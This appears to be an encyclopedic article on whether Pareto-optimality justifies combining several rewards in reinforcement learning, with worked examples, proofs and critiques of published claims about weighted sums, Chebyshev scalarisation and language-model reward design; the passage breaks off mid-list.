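# Pareto-optimality as a justification for combining several rewards in reinforcement learning

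## What does it mean for a policy or a training signal to be Pareto-optimal?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use this method to train large language models, where an action is usually a whole written answer and the score may come from an answer key, a checking program or a second model. They usually want more than one quality in an answer, such as being correct, short, harmless and in the required format, and each quality may have its own score. Standard training algorithms work with a single score, so developers combine them.

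Pareto-optimality is a concept from economics, where an allocation of goods is Pareto-optimal if no other allocation would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. In training, scores take the place of people, and a system is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one score without doing worse on another. Some researchers cite this property as a reason to train on combined scores.

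### Policies, returns and weighted sums

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, either the action to take or the probabilities of the possible actions. Policies of the first sort are deterministic, those of the second stochastic. A language model is a stochastic policy, since for any prompt it assigns a probability to every answer it could write. One run of a policy from start to finish is an episode. It may have many steps, as when a model calls one software tool after another, or only one, as when a model answers a question and stops. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the total reward of an episode, its return, as

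$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $\tau$ is the record of the episode, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Chance enters into which episode occurs, so training aims at the average return over all the episodes that the policy might produce. This average is the policy's expected return.

Suppose there are $m$ component rewards, such as correctness and brevity. A policy $\pi$ has an expected return $V_i(\pi)$ on each of them, and these returns form a vector, $V(\pi) = (V_1(\pi), \dots, V_m(\pi))$. Often neither of two such vectors is larger than the other, because each is higher on some reward. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore writes the task as several maximisation problems at once, which in general have no common solution, and calls the weighted sum the "dominant practical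 workaround".

The workaround has the technical name linear scalarisation. Developers choose fixed, non-negative weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and train on

$$r = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_m r_m$$

This $r$ is a composite reward, meaning a single training number computed from component rewards. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the expected return of the weighted sum is $w_1 V_1(\pi) + \dots + w_m V_m(\pi)$. The rule for scoring single answers therefore also ranks whole policies by their vectors of expected returns. This argument does not work for composites in which one component multiplies another or switches it off.

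### Dominance and the Pareto front

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic definitions for policies. Let $\Pi$ be the class of policies under consideration.

- A policy $\pi'$ *dominates* $\pi$ if $V_i(\pi') \ge V_i(\pi)$ for every component $i$ and $V_j(\pi') > V_j(\pi)$ for at least one component $j$.
- A policy is *Pareto-optimal* in $\Pi$ if no policy in $\Pi$ dominates it.
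- A policy is *weakly Pareto-optimal* in $\Pi$ if no policy in $\Pi$ is strictly better on every component at once.

The *Pareto front* is the set of expected-return vectors of the Pareto-optimal policies. Usage varies, and Qiu and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the set of policies instead. The set of vectors is more convenient because many policies can have the same vector.

The strict inequality in the first definition is easy to overlook, but it prevents a policy from being excluded by comparison with itself. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025), a method for allocating scarce resources such as health workers' outreach calls, omits it and excludes any policy for which some feasible policy is at least as good on both objectives. Every policy is at least as good as itself, so the frontier, read literally, is empty. This is a slip of notation, and the intended meaning is clear.

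An action can be weakly Pareto-optimal even if another action is better on one reward and equal on the other. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, one action has rewards (0.8, 0.2) and another has (0.8, 0.7). No action in the example scores above 0.8 on the first reward, so none is strictly better than (0.8, 0.2) on both, and that action is weakly Pareto-optimal. Yet switching to the other action would raise the second reward by 0.5 without lowering the first.

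A one-step problem with four possible actions and two rewards, correctness and brevity, is enough to illustrate the definitions.

| Action | Correctness | Brevity | Does another action dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | No: every other action scores lower on correctness |
| a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No: every other action scores lower on brevity |
| a3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes: a4 scores higher on both |
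| a4 | 0.65 | 0.3 | No: a1 is worse on brevity, a2 on correctness, a3 on both |

If a policy must choose a single action, then a1, a2 and a4 are Pareto-optimal, and their three vectors form the Pareto front. The definitions do not rank these three actions against each other.

### Optimal among which policies, and on which components?

Only a4 dominates a3, since a1 is worse than a3 on brevity and a2 is worse on correctness. If a4 is removed from the class, perhaps because the model under training never produces it, a3 becomes Pareto-optimal although its scores have not changed. Enlarging the class can make a4 lose Pareto-optimality too. If a policy may choose at random between a1 and a2, then with suitable probabilities it does better than a4 on both rewards on average.

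Which policies are Pareto-optimal depends just as much on the list of reward components. If correctness were the only reward, only a1 would be Pareto-optimal. If safety were a third reward and a3 scored highest on it, a3 would become Pareto-optimal. Calling a policy "Pareto-optimal" is therefore incomplete without specifying the class of policies and the list of components.

One must also choose whether to compare whole policies or single answers. *GPDPO* (2026), a training method for language models, applies dominance to pairs of answers. This is a reasonable way to obtain a training signal, but a policy that gives only undominated answers can still be dominated. Suppose that two prompts are equally common and that answers are scored on two rewards. The possible answers to the first prompt score (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and those to the second score (0.1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither answer to either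 prompt dominates the other. A policy that gives the (0, 0.1) answer to the first prompt and the (0.1, 0) answer to the second averages (0.05, 0.05). The policy that gives the other answer to each prompt averages (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates the first.

A composite reward can be called Pareto-optimal only in the sense that the policies that maximise it are Pareto-optimal. Pareto dominance compares policies by their expected returns, and a reward function has no expected returns of its own. Even if a reward is Pareto-optimal in this sense, a real training run may stop at a policy that doesn't maximise it, and that policy may not be Pareto-optimal.

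### Composite rewards in language-model training

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, train a guard model to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Its reward is $\alpha$ times a format component plus $(1-\alpha)$ times an accuracy component, which Zheng and colleagues call linear scalarisation. The format component is 1 if the model reasons first and then gives its verdict in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy component is 1 if both the verdict and the format are right, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is therefore 0 for a malformed output, $\alpha$ for a well-formed wrong verdict and 1 for a well-formed right one. The paper requires only that $\alpha$ be positive, but $\alpha$ must also be below 1 for accuracy to have a positive weight.

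*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a composite reward for agents that use software tools. The reward is an alignment score from 0 to 3 plus a format score from 0 to 2, minus a length penalty. The penalty is zero for turns of up to 400 tokens (the word-pieces in which a model reads and writes) and then rises steadily, reaching 1 at 800. The three terms have no explicit weights, but their ranges partly act as weights.

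The alignment term in this composite doesn't quite fit the definitions. A judge model compares every pair among the four episodes sampled for a prompt, and an episode earns 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie. Each of the six pairs contributes one point in total, so the group's average alignment score is always 1.5, however good or bad the episodes are. A training algorithm can use the scores to decide which of the four episodes to favour, but the average can't be used to compare policies. Applying Pareto-optimality here would require a fixed outside set of episodes for the comparison.

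Other composite rewards have more terms or less even weights. *PRIME* (2026), which trains models to carry out algorithms step by step, gives task completion a default weight of 10, verification 1, efficiency 0.5 and format 0.1. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes thirty-four weighted scores and penalties for a model that transcribes documents, and a gate that reduces the credit for content when an output is far too long or too short. The model's developers did not add a direct penalty for short outputs because an empty output could then score higher than one that transcribed half the page.

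Each of these composites gives one number per answer, and in much current work that number goes into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. In the standard procedure, as described in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), it first adds up each answer's weighted rewards, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how much a training step raises or lowers that answer's probability.

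### The argument from Pareto-optimality

Most developers who use composite rewards offer no theory for them, but two recent papers justify them by appealing to Pareto-optimality. Xiong and Tambe use a language model to translate officials' wishes, such as giving some priority to elderly patients, into an extra reward on top of an existing one. They claim that the procedure converges to Pareto-optimal trade-offs between the two objectives. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, use a setup closer to ordinary language-model training. They train a model that reasons about images and videos, and reward it for a correct answer, for pointing at the right objects (grounding) and for reasoning that supports the answer. They argue that combining such rewards guides the model towards "global Pareto optimality", even when the individual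 scores are noisy.

Their composite reward is gated, meaning that some components count only if another is satisfied. In their experiments, a wrong answer gets 0 however good its grounding. A right answer gets a weighted average of its accuracy, grounding and reasoning scores, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. If its grounding and reasoning scores are both zero, it still gets 1/2.1, or about 0.48.

Their proofs also use a looser definition of Pareto-optimality than the standard one. They compare single answers, and one answer dominates another only if it is better by some margin $\delta$ on every component. If $\delta$ is 0.1 in the four-action example, a4 no longer dominates a3, because it is better on correctness by only 0.05. All four actions then count as optimal.

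Neither paper sets the argument out step by step for composite rewards in general. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. Every component matters: a gain on one component reward, with no loss on the others, makes the result better.
2. The composite reward is a weighted sum of the components, and every weight is positive.
3. A policy that maximises such a sum is Pareto-optimal.
4. Therefore the composite reward is effective.

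The true reward is the criterion the designers would use to judge the result, and the training signal may capture only part of it. A composite is effective if training on it produces a policy that does well by the true reward. Defining "effective" this way avoids simply repeating premise 3.

Premise 1 is a claim about measurement. It requires the component scores to track what the designers want, and to keep doing so as training pushes the scores up. Premise 2 requires that a single fixed reward can express the objectives and that the composite in use is a positively weighted sum of the listed components. Where there are gates, the second condition has to be checked case by case. Premise 3 is a mathematical claim, so it requires a proof and a statement of the class of policies for which it holds. In outline, the proof is that a policy dominating the supposed maximiser would have a higher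 weighted sum.

The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Training also has to maximise the composite, or come close. Pareto-optimality has to exclude enough poor policies for "effective" to follow from it, which is far from obvious when a1 qualifies with no brevity at all. And since effectiveness is a claim about the true reward, testing it requires a method that does not rely on the composite's score.

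## When does a weighted sum give Pareto-optimal policies, and can it give all of them?

Premise 3 of the argument is that a policy maximising a positively weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. To prove this, let $\pi$ maximise $w_1V_1 + \dots + w_mV_m$ over a class of policies $\Pi$, with every weight greater than zero.

1. Suppose that some policy $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ dominates $\pi$. Then $V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi)$ is never negative, and it is positive for at least one component $j$.
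2. Multiply each difference by its weight and add. No term is negative and term $j$ is positive, so $\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi') > \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$.
3. But $\pi$ has the highest weighted sum in $\Pi$, so no such $\pi'$ exists.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this for any class of policies, so it holds for deterministic policies, stochastic policies, and the policies that a particular neural network can represent.

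The theorem covers exact maximisers. If a policy falls short of the highest weighted sum by $\varepsilon$, another policy may dominate it, and may be better on component $j$ by as much as $\varepsilon / w_j$. This difference can be large when the weight is small. *PRIME*, for example, gives format a weight of 0.1, so a policy 0.05 below the maximum could be 0.5 worse on format than another policy that equals it on everything else.

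Step 2 can fail if a weight is exactly zero, because the only improvement may be on the component with that weight. An example by Qiu and colleagues includes the actions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With weights of 1 and 0, both actions maximise the weighted sum at 0.8, even though (0.8, 0.7) dominates (0.8, 0.2). With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the dominating action has the higher sum, 0.799 compared with 0.794. For the same reason, $\alpha$ in the guard model RSafe has to be below 1.

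A policy that maximizes the weighted sum is still weakly Pareto-optimal when some weights are zero, provided that at least one is positive. Any policy that was strictly better on every component would have a higher sum, because it would be better on the components with positive weight.

### A policy that no weights select

The converse question is whether every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Those that do are *supported*, and those that don't are *unsupported*.

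In the four-action example, a4 is unsupported if the policy must choose a single action. Let $w$ be the weight on correctness and $1-w$ the weight on brevity. The weighted sum is $w$ for a1, 0.5 for a2 and $0.3 + 0.35w$ for a4. So a4 matches or beats a1 only when $w$ is at most 0.46, and a2 only when $w$ is at least 0.57, and no weight meets both conditions.

A randomised policy can dominate a4. For example, playing a1 with probability 0.3 and a2 with probability 0.7 gives an expected correctness of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, the same as a4's, and an expected brevity of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, higher than a4's 0.3.

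The general result behind this is the supporting-hyperplane theorem. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If $K$ is a convex set and $v$ is a point on its boundary, the theorem provides weights $w$, not all zero, such that

$$w_1u_1 + \dots + w_mu_m \le w_1v_1 + \dots + w_mv_m \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } K.$$

Let $K$ be the set of expected-return vectors and $v$ the vector of a Pareto-optimal policy. In two dimensions, the theorem means that a straight line can touch $K$ at $v$ with all of $K$ on one side. The theorem alone would allow negative weights, so Grand-Clément uses a closely related argument. Because $v$ is Pareto-optimal, $K$ does not overlap the region of vectors that are better than $v$ on every component. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane through $v$ separates them. The better region extends without limit in the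 direction of every component, so it can stay on one side of the hyperplane only if no weight is negative.

If the set of expected returns is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. The single-action policies in the example give only four points, which do not form a convex set, and a4 lies below the line between a1 and a2.

### Why randomisation makes the set of returns convex

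Suppose that before each episode an agent chooses to follow $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi'$ otherwise. The vector of expected returns is then $\lambda V(\pi) + (1-\lambda)V(\pi')$. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 covers the whole segment between $V(\pi)$ and $V(\pi')$, so any class of policies that contains all such mixtures has a convex set of expected returns.

A language model can imitate the coin toss without storing its result. Grand-Clément constructs a policy that needs only the history of the episode. For text and a fair coin, this policy averages the next-token probabilities of two models, weighting each model in proportion to how likely it was to have written the text so far. A language model has access to all the preceding text, so it has the information it needs, though a particular network may not be able to compute the average.

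Much of the theory concerns stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and not on an earlier coin toss. Averaging the action probabilities of two such policies doesn't in general average their returns, because a different action in one state changes which states come next. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of returns for stochastic stationary policies is nonetheless convex when there are finitely many states and actions. They report that for more than a decade researchers thought this set was non-convex, which was the main reason for believing that weighted sums could not find every Pareto-optimal policy.

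One of their two proofs uses visit counts. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the average discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return on component $i$ is then $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$, so averaging two policies' visit counts averages their returns. A stationary policy can produce these averaged counts by choosing $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_b \mu(s,b)$, where $\mu$ now denotes the averaged counts. Lu, Herman and Yu trace the convexity of visit counts to work on constrained decision problems, starting with a book from 1983, so the belief could have been corrected earlier.

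With finitely many states and actions, the set of returns is also a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Each corner is the return vector of a deterministic policy. Grand-Clément shows that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises a weighted sum whose weights are all strictly positive, and Qiu and colleagues prove the same for episodes of fixed length. If all the components also share the same transition probabilities, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise such a sum.

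For language models, a Pareto-optimal policy must therefore trade the rewards against each other at the same rate on every prompt. In the earlier example of two equally common prompts, the possible answers to the first score (1, 0) or (0, 0.1), and those to the second score (0.1, 0) or (0, 1). Choosing (0, 0.1) for the first prompt maximises the weighted sum only if the weight on the first reward is at most 1/11. Choosing (0.1, 0) for the second requires a weight of at least 10/11. No single weight meets both conditions, so another policy dominates the one that makes both choices.

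### A published version of the theorem

In VORTEX, Xiong and Tambe score a policy by its task utility $U$ and by $C$, the divergence between the mix of people it serves and the mix that officials want. They base the method on their Theorem 2, according to which a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises $\lambda U - (1-\lambda)C$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, inclusive.

The "if" half is false as stated, because $\lambda = 1$ puts zero weight on the officials' preference. If outreach calls do equal good to younger and older patients, a policy that calls only younger patients has the same utility as one that divides the calls as the officials wish. Both maximise the sum at $\lambda = 1$, but the first is dominated by the second. In their proof, Xiong and Tambe assume that $\lambda$ is above 0 but omit the condition that it be below 1, which the strict inequality in their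 last step requires.

The "only if" half needs convexity, which appears in neither the statement nor the proof. The proof uses the separating-hyperplane theorem, which applies to convex sets. The paper does assume that $C$ is convex later, in a different theorem about convergence. That assumption would be enough here if the planner could also randomise between allocations, with the shares of people served averaging accordingly. A mixture would then have the average utility and at most the average divergence, so the frontier would have no dent. But Xiong and Tambe define a policy as a map from states to actions, which suggests deterministic policies. With these, an unsupported trade-off like a4 is possible.

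Restricting $\lambda$ to values strictly between 0 and 1 would make the "if" half true but the "only if" half false. Suppose the possible values of two objectives fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but it maximises a weighted sum only when the second objective has zero weight. It is therefore safer to state the two halves separately. A maximiser with $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal, and in the convex case a Pareto-optimal policy is a maximiser for some $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 inclusive.

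### Why almost all weights lead to a corner

Even when suitable weights exist, a developer may not be able to use them to obtain the policy they want. On a polytope, a weighted sum usually has its maximum at a single corner. Points between corners also maximise it only when the weights are exactly perpendicular to an edge or a face, and then all the points on that edge or face tie.

The running example by Lu, Herman and Yu has two states, two actions in each, and a discount factor of 0.5. Starting from the first state, its four deterministic policies have the returns (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). The policy with returns (4, 8.5) is best if the weight on the first reward is below 1/6, the one with (6.5, 8) is best between 1/6 and 1/2, and the one with (12.5, 2) is best above 1/2. Every other trade-off on the front requires randomisation and maximises the sum only at a weight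 of exactly 1/6 or exactly 1/2. Even then, it only ties with the deterministic policies on either side. As with a4, no deterministic policy dominates the policy with returns (10, 2.5), but no weights select it, and a mixture of (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) beats it on both rewards.

Lu, Herman and Yu recommend adding a bonus for randomness, $\alpha f(\pi(s))$, to every component reward. Here $f$ is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as their entropy, and $\alpha$ sets the bonus's strength. The bonus makes the flat parts of the front curve, so each vector of positive weights has a single best return vector, and a small change in the weights moves it only slightly. They tested CAPQL, an algorithm that uses this bonus, on four simulated robot tasks, with weights fairly close to equal. It outperformed two earlier methods based on weighted sums, and its results varied much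 less between training runs than those of a continuous-action version of one of them.

Adding an entropy bonus can produce a policy that is not Pareto-optimal for the original rewards, as the four-action example shows. With equal weights and a bonus of strength $\alpha = 0.1$, the best policy plays a1 and a2 with probability 0.32 each, a4 with probability 0.25 and a3 with probability 0.12. Its expected correctness is 0.71 and its expected brevity is 0.26. A mixture of a1 and a2 alone could have the same correctness with a brevity of 0.29. A smaller $\alpha$ narrows this gap but also gives the weights less control over the trade-off. On one of the robot tasks, Lu, Herman and Yu found that stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier until, at the largest value they tried, final performance dropped.

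### Do fixed weights "provably fail"?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that linear scalarisation with fixed weights will "provably fail" to capture non-convex Pareto fronts, and present this as a serious problem for language models. They use the same geometric argument that excludes a4, that a weighted sum corresponds to a hyperplane, which cannot touch the set of returns inside a dent. The argument is correct for fronts with dents. But the coin-toss argument shows that the class of all stochastic policies has no dents, so their conclusion does not apply to that class.

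The expected returns of a language model are, as they also point out, a highly non-linear function of its parameters, but this doesn't determine the shape of the front. For example, a policy with one parameter $\theta$ might play a1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a2 otherwise. Each expected return is then an S-shaped function of $\theta$, yet the policy's return vectors all lie on the straight line between those of a1 and a2. Non-linearity can make the best policy hard for a training algorithm to find, but that is a separate problem.

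The Pareto front can have a dent if the network cannot represent some mixtures of policies. Suppose a policy writes two letters, each of them A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and the second letter cannot depend on the first. One reward is 1 for AA, another is 1 for BB, and both are otherwise 0, so the expected returns are $(p^2, (1-p)^2)$. At $p = 0.5$ they are (0.25, 0.25). No other value of $p$ is better on both rewards, but every weighted sum is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. If the second letter could depend on the first, the policy could write AA half the time and BB half the time, for expected returns of (0.5, 0.5).

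Real language models condition on the text they have already generated, and they can represent many mixtures, but not all. Whether a given network's front has dents large enough to matter is an empirical question, and the theorem that Lu, Wang and colleagues cite doesn't settle it. The claim that fixed weights provably fail is safe for deterministic policies and may hold for a restricted network.

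### Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure, a small test problem devised by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, is the standard illustration of an unsupported trade-off. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) used it to show the limits of weighted sums. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid with ten treasures, with the more valuable ones farther away. One reward is the value of the treasure and the other is −1 for each step. The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies.

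Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, give discounted returns for several of these routes. Without the discount, the treasures are 1 after 1 step, 2 after 3 steps, 3 after 5, 24 after 13, 74 after 17 and 124 after 19. If a weighted sum subtracts $c$ units of treasure per step, the nearest treasure is worth $1 - c$ and the farthest $124 - 19c$, and the two are equal when $c$ is about 6.8. The submarine should always go for 124 when $c$ is below that value and for 1 when it is above. No value of $c$ makes any of the intermediate treasures the best choice. For example, when $c$ is about 6.8, 74 after 17 steps is worth −42, while the nearest and farthest treasures are both worth about −6.

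A submarine that randomises its first move can do better on average than these eight intermediate routes. If it heads for the treasure of 124 with probability 0.59 and otherwise takes the treasure of 1, it collects an average of 74 in about 11.7 steps, while the direct route to 74 takes 17. Van Moffaert and colleagues write that a weighted sum can only find policies in convex regions of the Pareto front. That is right for the deterministic policies in their experiments, but once the submarine may randomise, the eight intermediate routes are no longer Pareto-optimal in expected return. The gamble may not suit someone who needs a treasure of 74 every time.

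### Chebyshev scalarisation

To reach unsupported policies, Van Moffaert and colleagues brought a non-linear formula, Chebyshev scalarisation, from evolutionary computation into reinforcement learning. It compares each expected return with a target $z_i$, set slightly above the best value that any policy achieves on that component alone, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ w_i\,\bigl(z_i - V_i(\pi)\bigr).$$

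In the four-action example, the targets are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity if we leave out the small extra amount. With both weights set to 0.5, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Policy | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| a4 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| a1 or a2, with probability 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.125 |

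If the policy must choose a single action, the Chebyshev formula selects a4, which no weighted sum can select. If the policy may randomise, the formula selects the even mixture of a1 and a2, whereas the weighted sum leaves a tie. Other weights select other mixtures, which is why Qiu and colleagues prefer the formula even for stochastic policies.

However, Chebyshev scalarisation guarantees only weak Pareto-optimality, even if every weight is positive. For example, a fifth action that scores (0.65, 0.35) would dominate a4, but both actions have their largest shortfall on correctness, where they miss the target by 0.35, so the formula gives them the same value. Qiu and colleagues prove that a unique minimiser is Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal policy is a minimiser for some choice of weights. They also study a smooth version of the formula that is better at separating Pareto-optimal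 policies from those that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.

Developers of language models face a further obstacle because the formula applies to expected returns and not to single answers. If a developer scored each answer by its own largest shortfall, a4 would score best of the four actions, and training would favour a4 over the mixtures that dominate it. Qiu and colleagues instead propose an algorithm that requires a bigger change than putting a new formula into the reward function. During training, it keeps updating a set of weights on the objectives and a separate best policy for each objective.

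Experiments with Chebyshev scalarisation have had mixed results. Van Moffaert and colleagues ran it and the weighted sum on Deep Sea Treasure with a range of weights and measured the hypervolume, which is the area of all outcomes no better than some solution found and no worse than a fixed reference point. The weighted sum averaged 762 and Chebyshev scalarisation 938. With their reference point of 25 steps and no treasure, the nearest and farthest treasures alone give an area of 124 × 6 + 1 × 18 = 762, which matches the theoretical prediction that the weighted sum finds only those two.

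Shah and Jeewa repeated the comparison with a standard software library. They trained one policy for each of eleven weightings, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged the results over ten trials. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs in a single run by checking which value vectors dominate which. Of the ten Pareto-optimal solutions, the weighted sum found two, Chebyshev scalarisation three and Pareto Q-learning nine. Suitable Chebyshev weights exist for all ten, but eleven weightings may have been too few to find them. Shah and Jeewa also saw training runs find solutions and then lose them. In addition, the algorithm reapplies the Chebyshev formula at every step to its current estimates, which need not minimise the largest shortfall over the whole episode.

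In their other test, the weighted sum did better. Four-Room is a larger problem with three objectives, in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes, and its true Pareto front is unknown. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum found 14 solutions and Chebyshev scalarisation found 11 according to the paper's text, or 12 and 9 according to its results table. Either way, Chebyshev scalarisation found fewer trade-offs, although in theory it can find more, and the two formulas found entirely different sets.

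Deterministic policies are preferable in some applications. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where a doctor might struggle to explain why a random number decided a patient's therapy. Qiu and colleagues left efficient algorithms for finding deterministic policies as an open question, because their own algorithms rely on mixtures. Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia (2026) address this question in *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their update rule for value estimates is modelled on the Chebyshev formula and takes the user's preferences as an input. They prove that the estimates never fall below the true Pareto front and converge to a set that covers it. From these estimates they extract a deterministic policy for any given preference, which is guaranteed to be approximately Pareto-optimal.

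## When can several objectives not be reduced to one fixed reward?

Premise 2 of the argument holds only if a positively weighted sum of the listed components expresses what the designers want. Designers often want something else, such as two qualities in the same answer, a decent result on the worst component, or a balance that changes over time. They can express some of these aims with a single reward that isn't a weighted sum, but no single reward can express the others.

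### Average first, or value each episode first?

Let $G = (G_1, \dots, G_m)$ be the component returns of one episode, so that $V(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ under the policy $\pi$. A utility function $u$ turns such a vector into one number. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, analyses two ways of applying it:

$$\text{scalarised expected returns:} \quad u\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]\bigr)$$

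$$\text{expected scalarised returns:} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[u(G)\bigr]$$

The top formula averages each component over many episodes and then applies $u$ to the averages. It suits a commuter who drives the same route every day and cares about the average journey. The bottom formula applies $u$ to each episode and then averages the results, which suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. The two formulas always agree if $u$ is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can rank policies in opposite orders.

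Gated rewards are an example. Suppose an answer earns one binary reward for being correct and another for being well formatted, and the composite reward is their product, so it is 1 only when the answer earns both. Policy A earns both rewards with probability 0.4 and otherwise earns neither. Policy B always earns exactly one of the two, with probability 0.5 for each.

| Policy | Expected components | Product of the averages | Average of the product |
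|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

B dominates A on expected correctness and expected format, but training on the product of the two rewards favours A. A is the right choice for a user who needs answers that are both correct and well formatted, because B never produces such an answer. If A and B are the only policies available, the policy that maximises the expected product is not Pareto-optimal for correctness and format.

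Whether A passes the Pareto test depends on which components the designers include. If they add "both succeed" as a third component, the vectors become (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and neither policy dominates the other.

The guard model RSafe has the same ambiguity. Its accuracy component rewards a correct verdict only if the format is also right, so its total reward is a positively weighted sum of format and joint success. A policy that maximises this sum is Pareto-optimal on those two objectives, but it need not be Pareto-optimal when format and verdict are scored separately. If A and B were guard models, with the verdict in place of the answer, A would average a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of $0.5\alpha$. A would therefore score higher for any $\alpha$ below 0.8, although B gets both the format and the verdict right more often than A does when each is scored separately.

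Comparing whole distributions of returns instead of averages doesn't rule out preferring a dominated policy. Rodriguez-Soto uses a definition of stochastic dominance in which one policy dominates another if, for every list of thresholds, it is no more likely to end up at or below all of them. B also dominates A in this sense. A fails on both rewards with probability 0.6 and B never does, and when each reward is considered separately, A fails with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. Citing earlier work, Rodriguez-Soto adds that anyone with a strictly increasing utility function would prefer the dominating policy. This is true for a single reward but not for two. The utility $G_1G_2 + 0.1(G_1 + G_2)$ is strictly increasing for returns between 0 and 1, and its average is 0.48 under A and 0.1 under B.

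### When does a best policy exist?

With a single reward and finitely many states and actions, there is always a best policy, and the same policy is best from every state. Rodriguez-Soto shows that both properties can fail when the utility is non-linear.

When an agent's utility is a discontinuous function of its average returns, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent chooses once between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its utility for average returns $(x, y)$ is $x/2 + y$, plus a bonus of 1 if $x$ is above zero. A policy that takes (1, 0) with probability $p$ has utility $2 - p/2$ if $p$ is positive and 1 if $p$ is zero. Any policy with positive $p$ can be improved by making $p$ smaller but still positive, so no policy is best. Rodriguez-Soto proves that if the utility is continuous in the average returns, then for any given starting state some stationary policy is best, though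 it may have to randomise. If the utility is instead a continuous function of the returns from a single episode, the corresponding result depends on a conjecture that the paper does not prove.

Even with a smooth utility, the best action in a state can depend on the rewards already collected. Suppose an agent's utility is the sum of the squares of its two reward totals, and it collects (1, 0) before choosing between (0, 6) and (4, 4). Its totals would be (1, 6), worth 37, or (5, 4), worth 41, so it should choose (4, 4). An agent that starts at the second step, with no earlier reward, compares 36 with 32 and should choose (0, 6).

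Rodriguez-Soto proves that one deterministic stationary policy is best from every state under scalarised expected returns if the utility is an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential. Under expected scalarised returns, the proof covers only weighted sums, with or without an added constant. An increasing transformation of the sum can make the result false even when there is just one reward. Suppose an agent collects 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and an equal chance of 10 or 30. Rodriguez-Soto constructs an increasing utility function under which the gamble has a higher expected utility than the certain 19 for an agent that already has the 10 (300 against 290), but a lower one for an agent that starts at the choice (155 against 181).

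### Objectives that no Markovian reward expresses

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if no weighted sum of a multi-objective task's component rewards ranks policies as the task does, then no Markovian reward does either.

The result has three assumptions. The task must rank policies by their expected returns alone. The replacement reward must keep the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor. It must also rank all stationary policies in the same order as the task. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the exact optimum, so a reward should also rank the inferior policies correctly. If designers only want one particular deterministic stationary policy to be optimal, some Markovian reward always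 achieves that. The weights in the theorem can be negative, so expressing a task as a single reward doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality.

Apart from degenerate cases, the theorem rules out several familiar objectives:

- putting one component first and using the next only to break ties;
- making the lowest expected return as high as possible;
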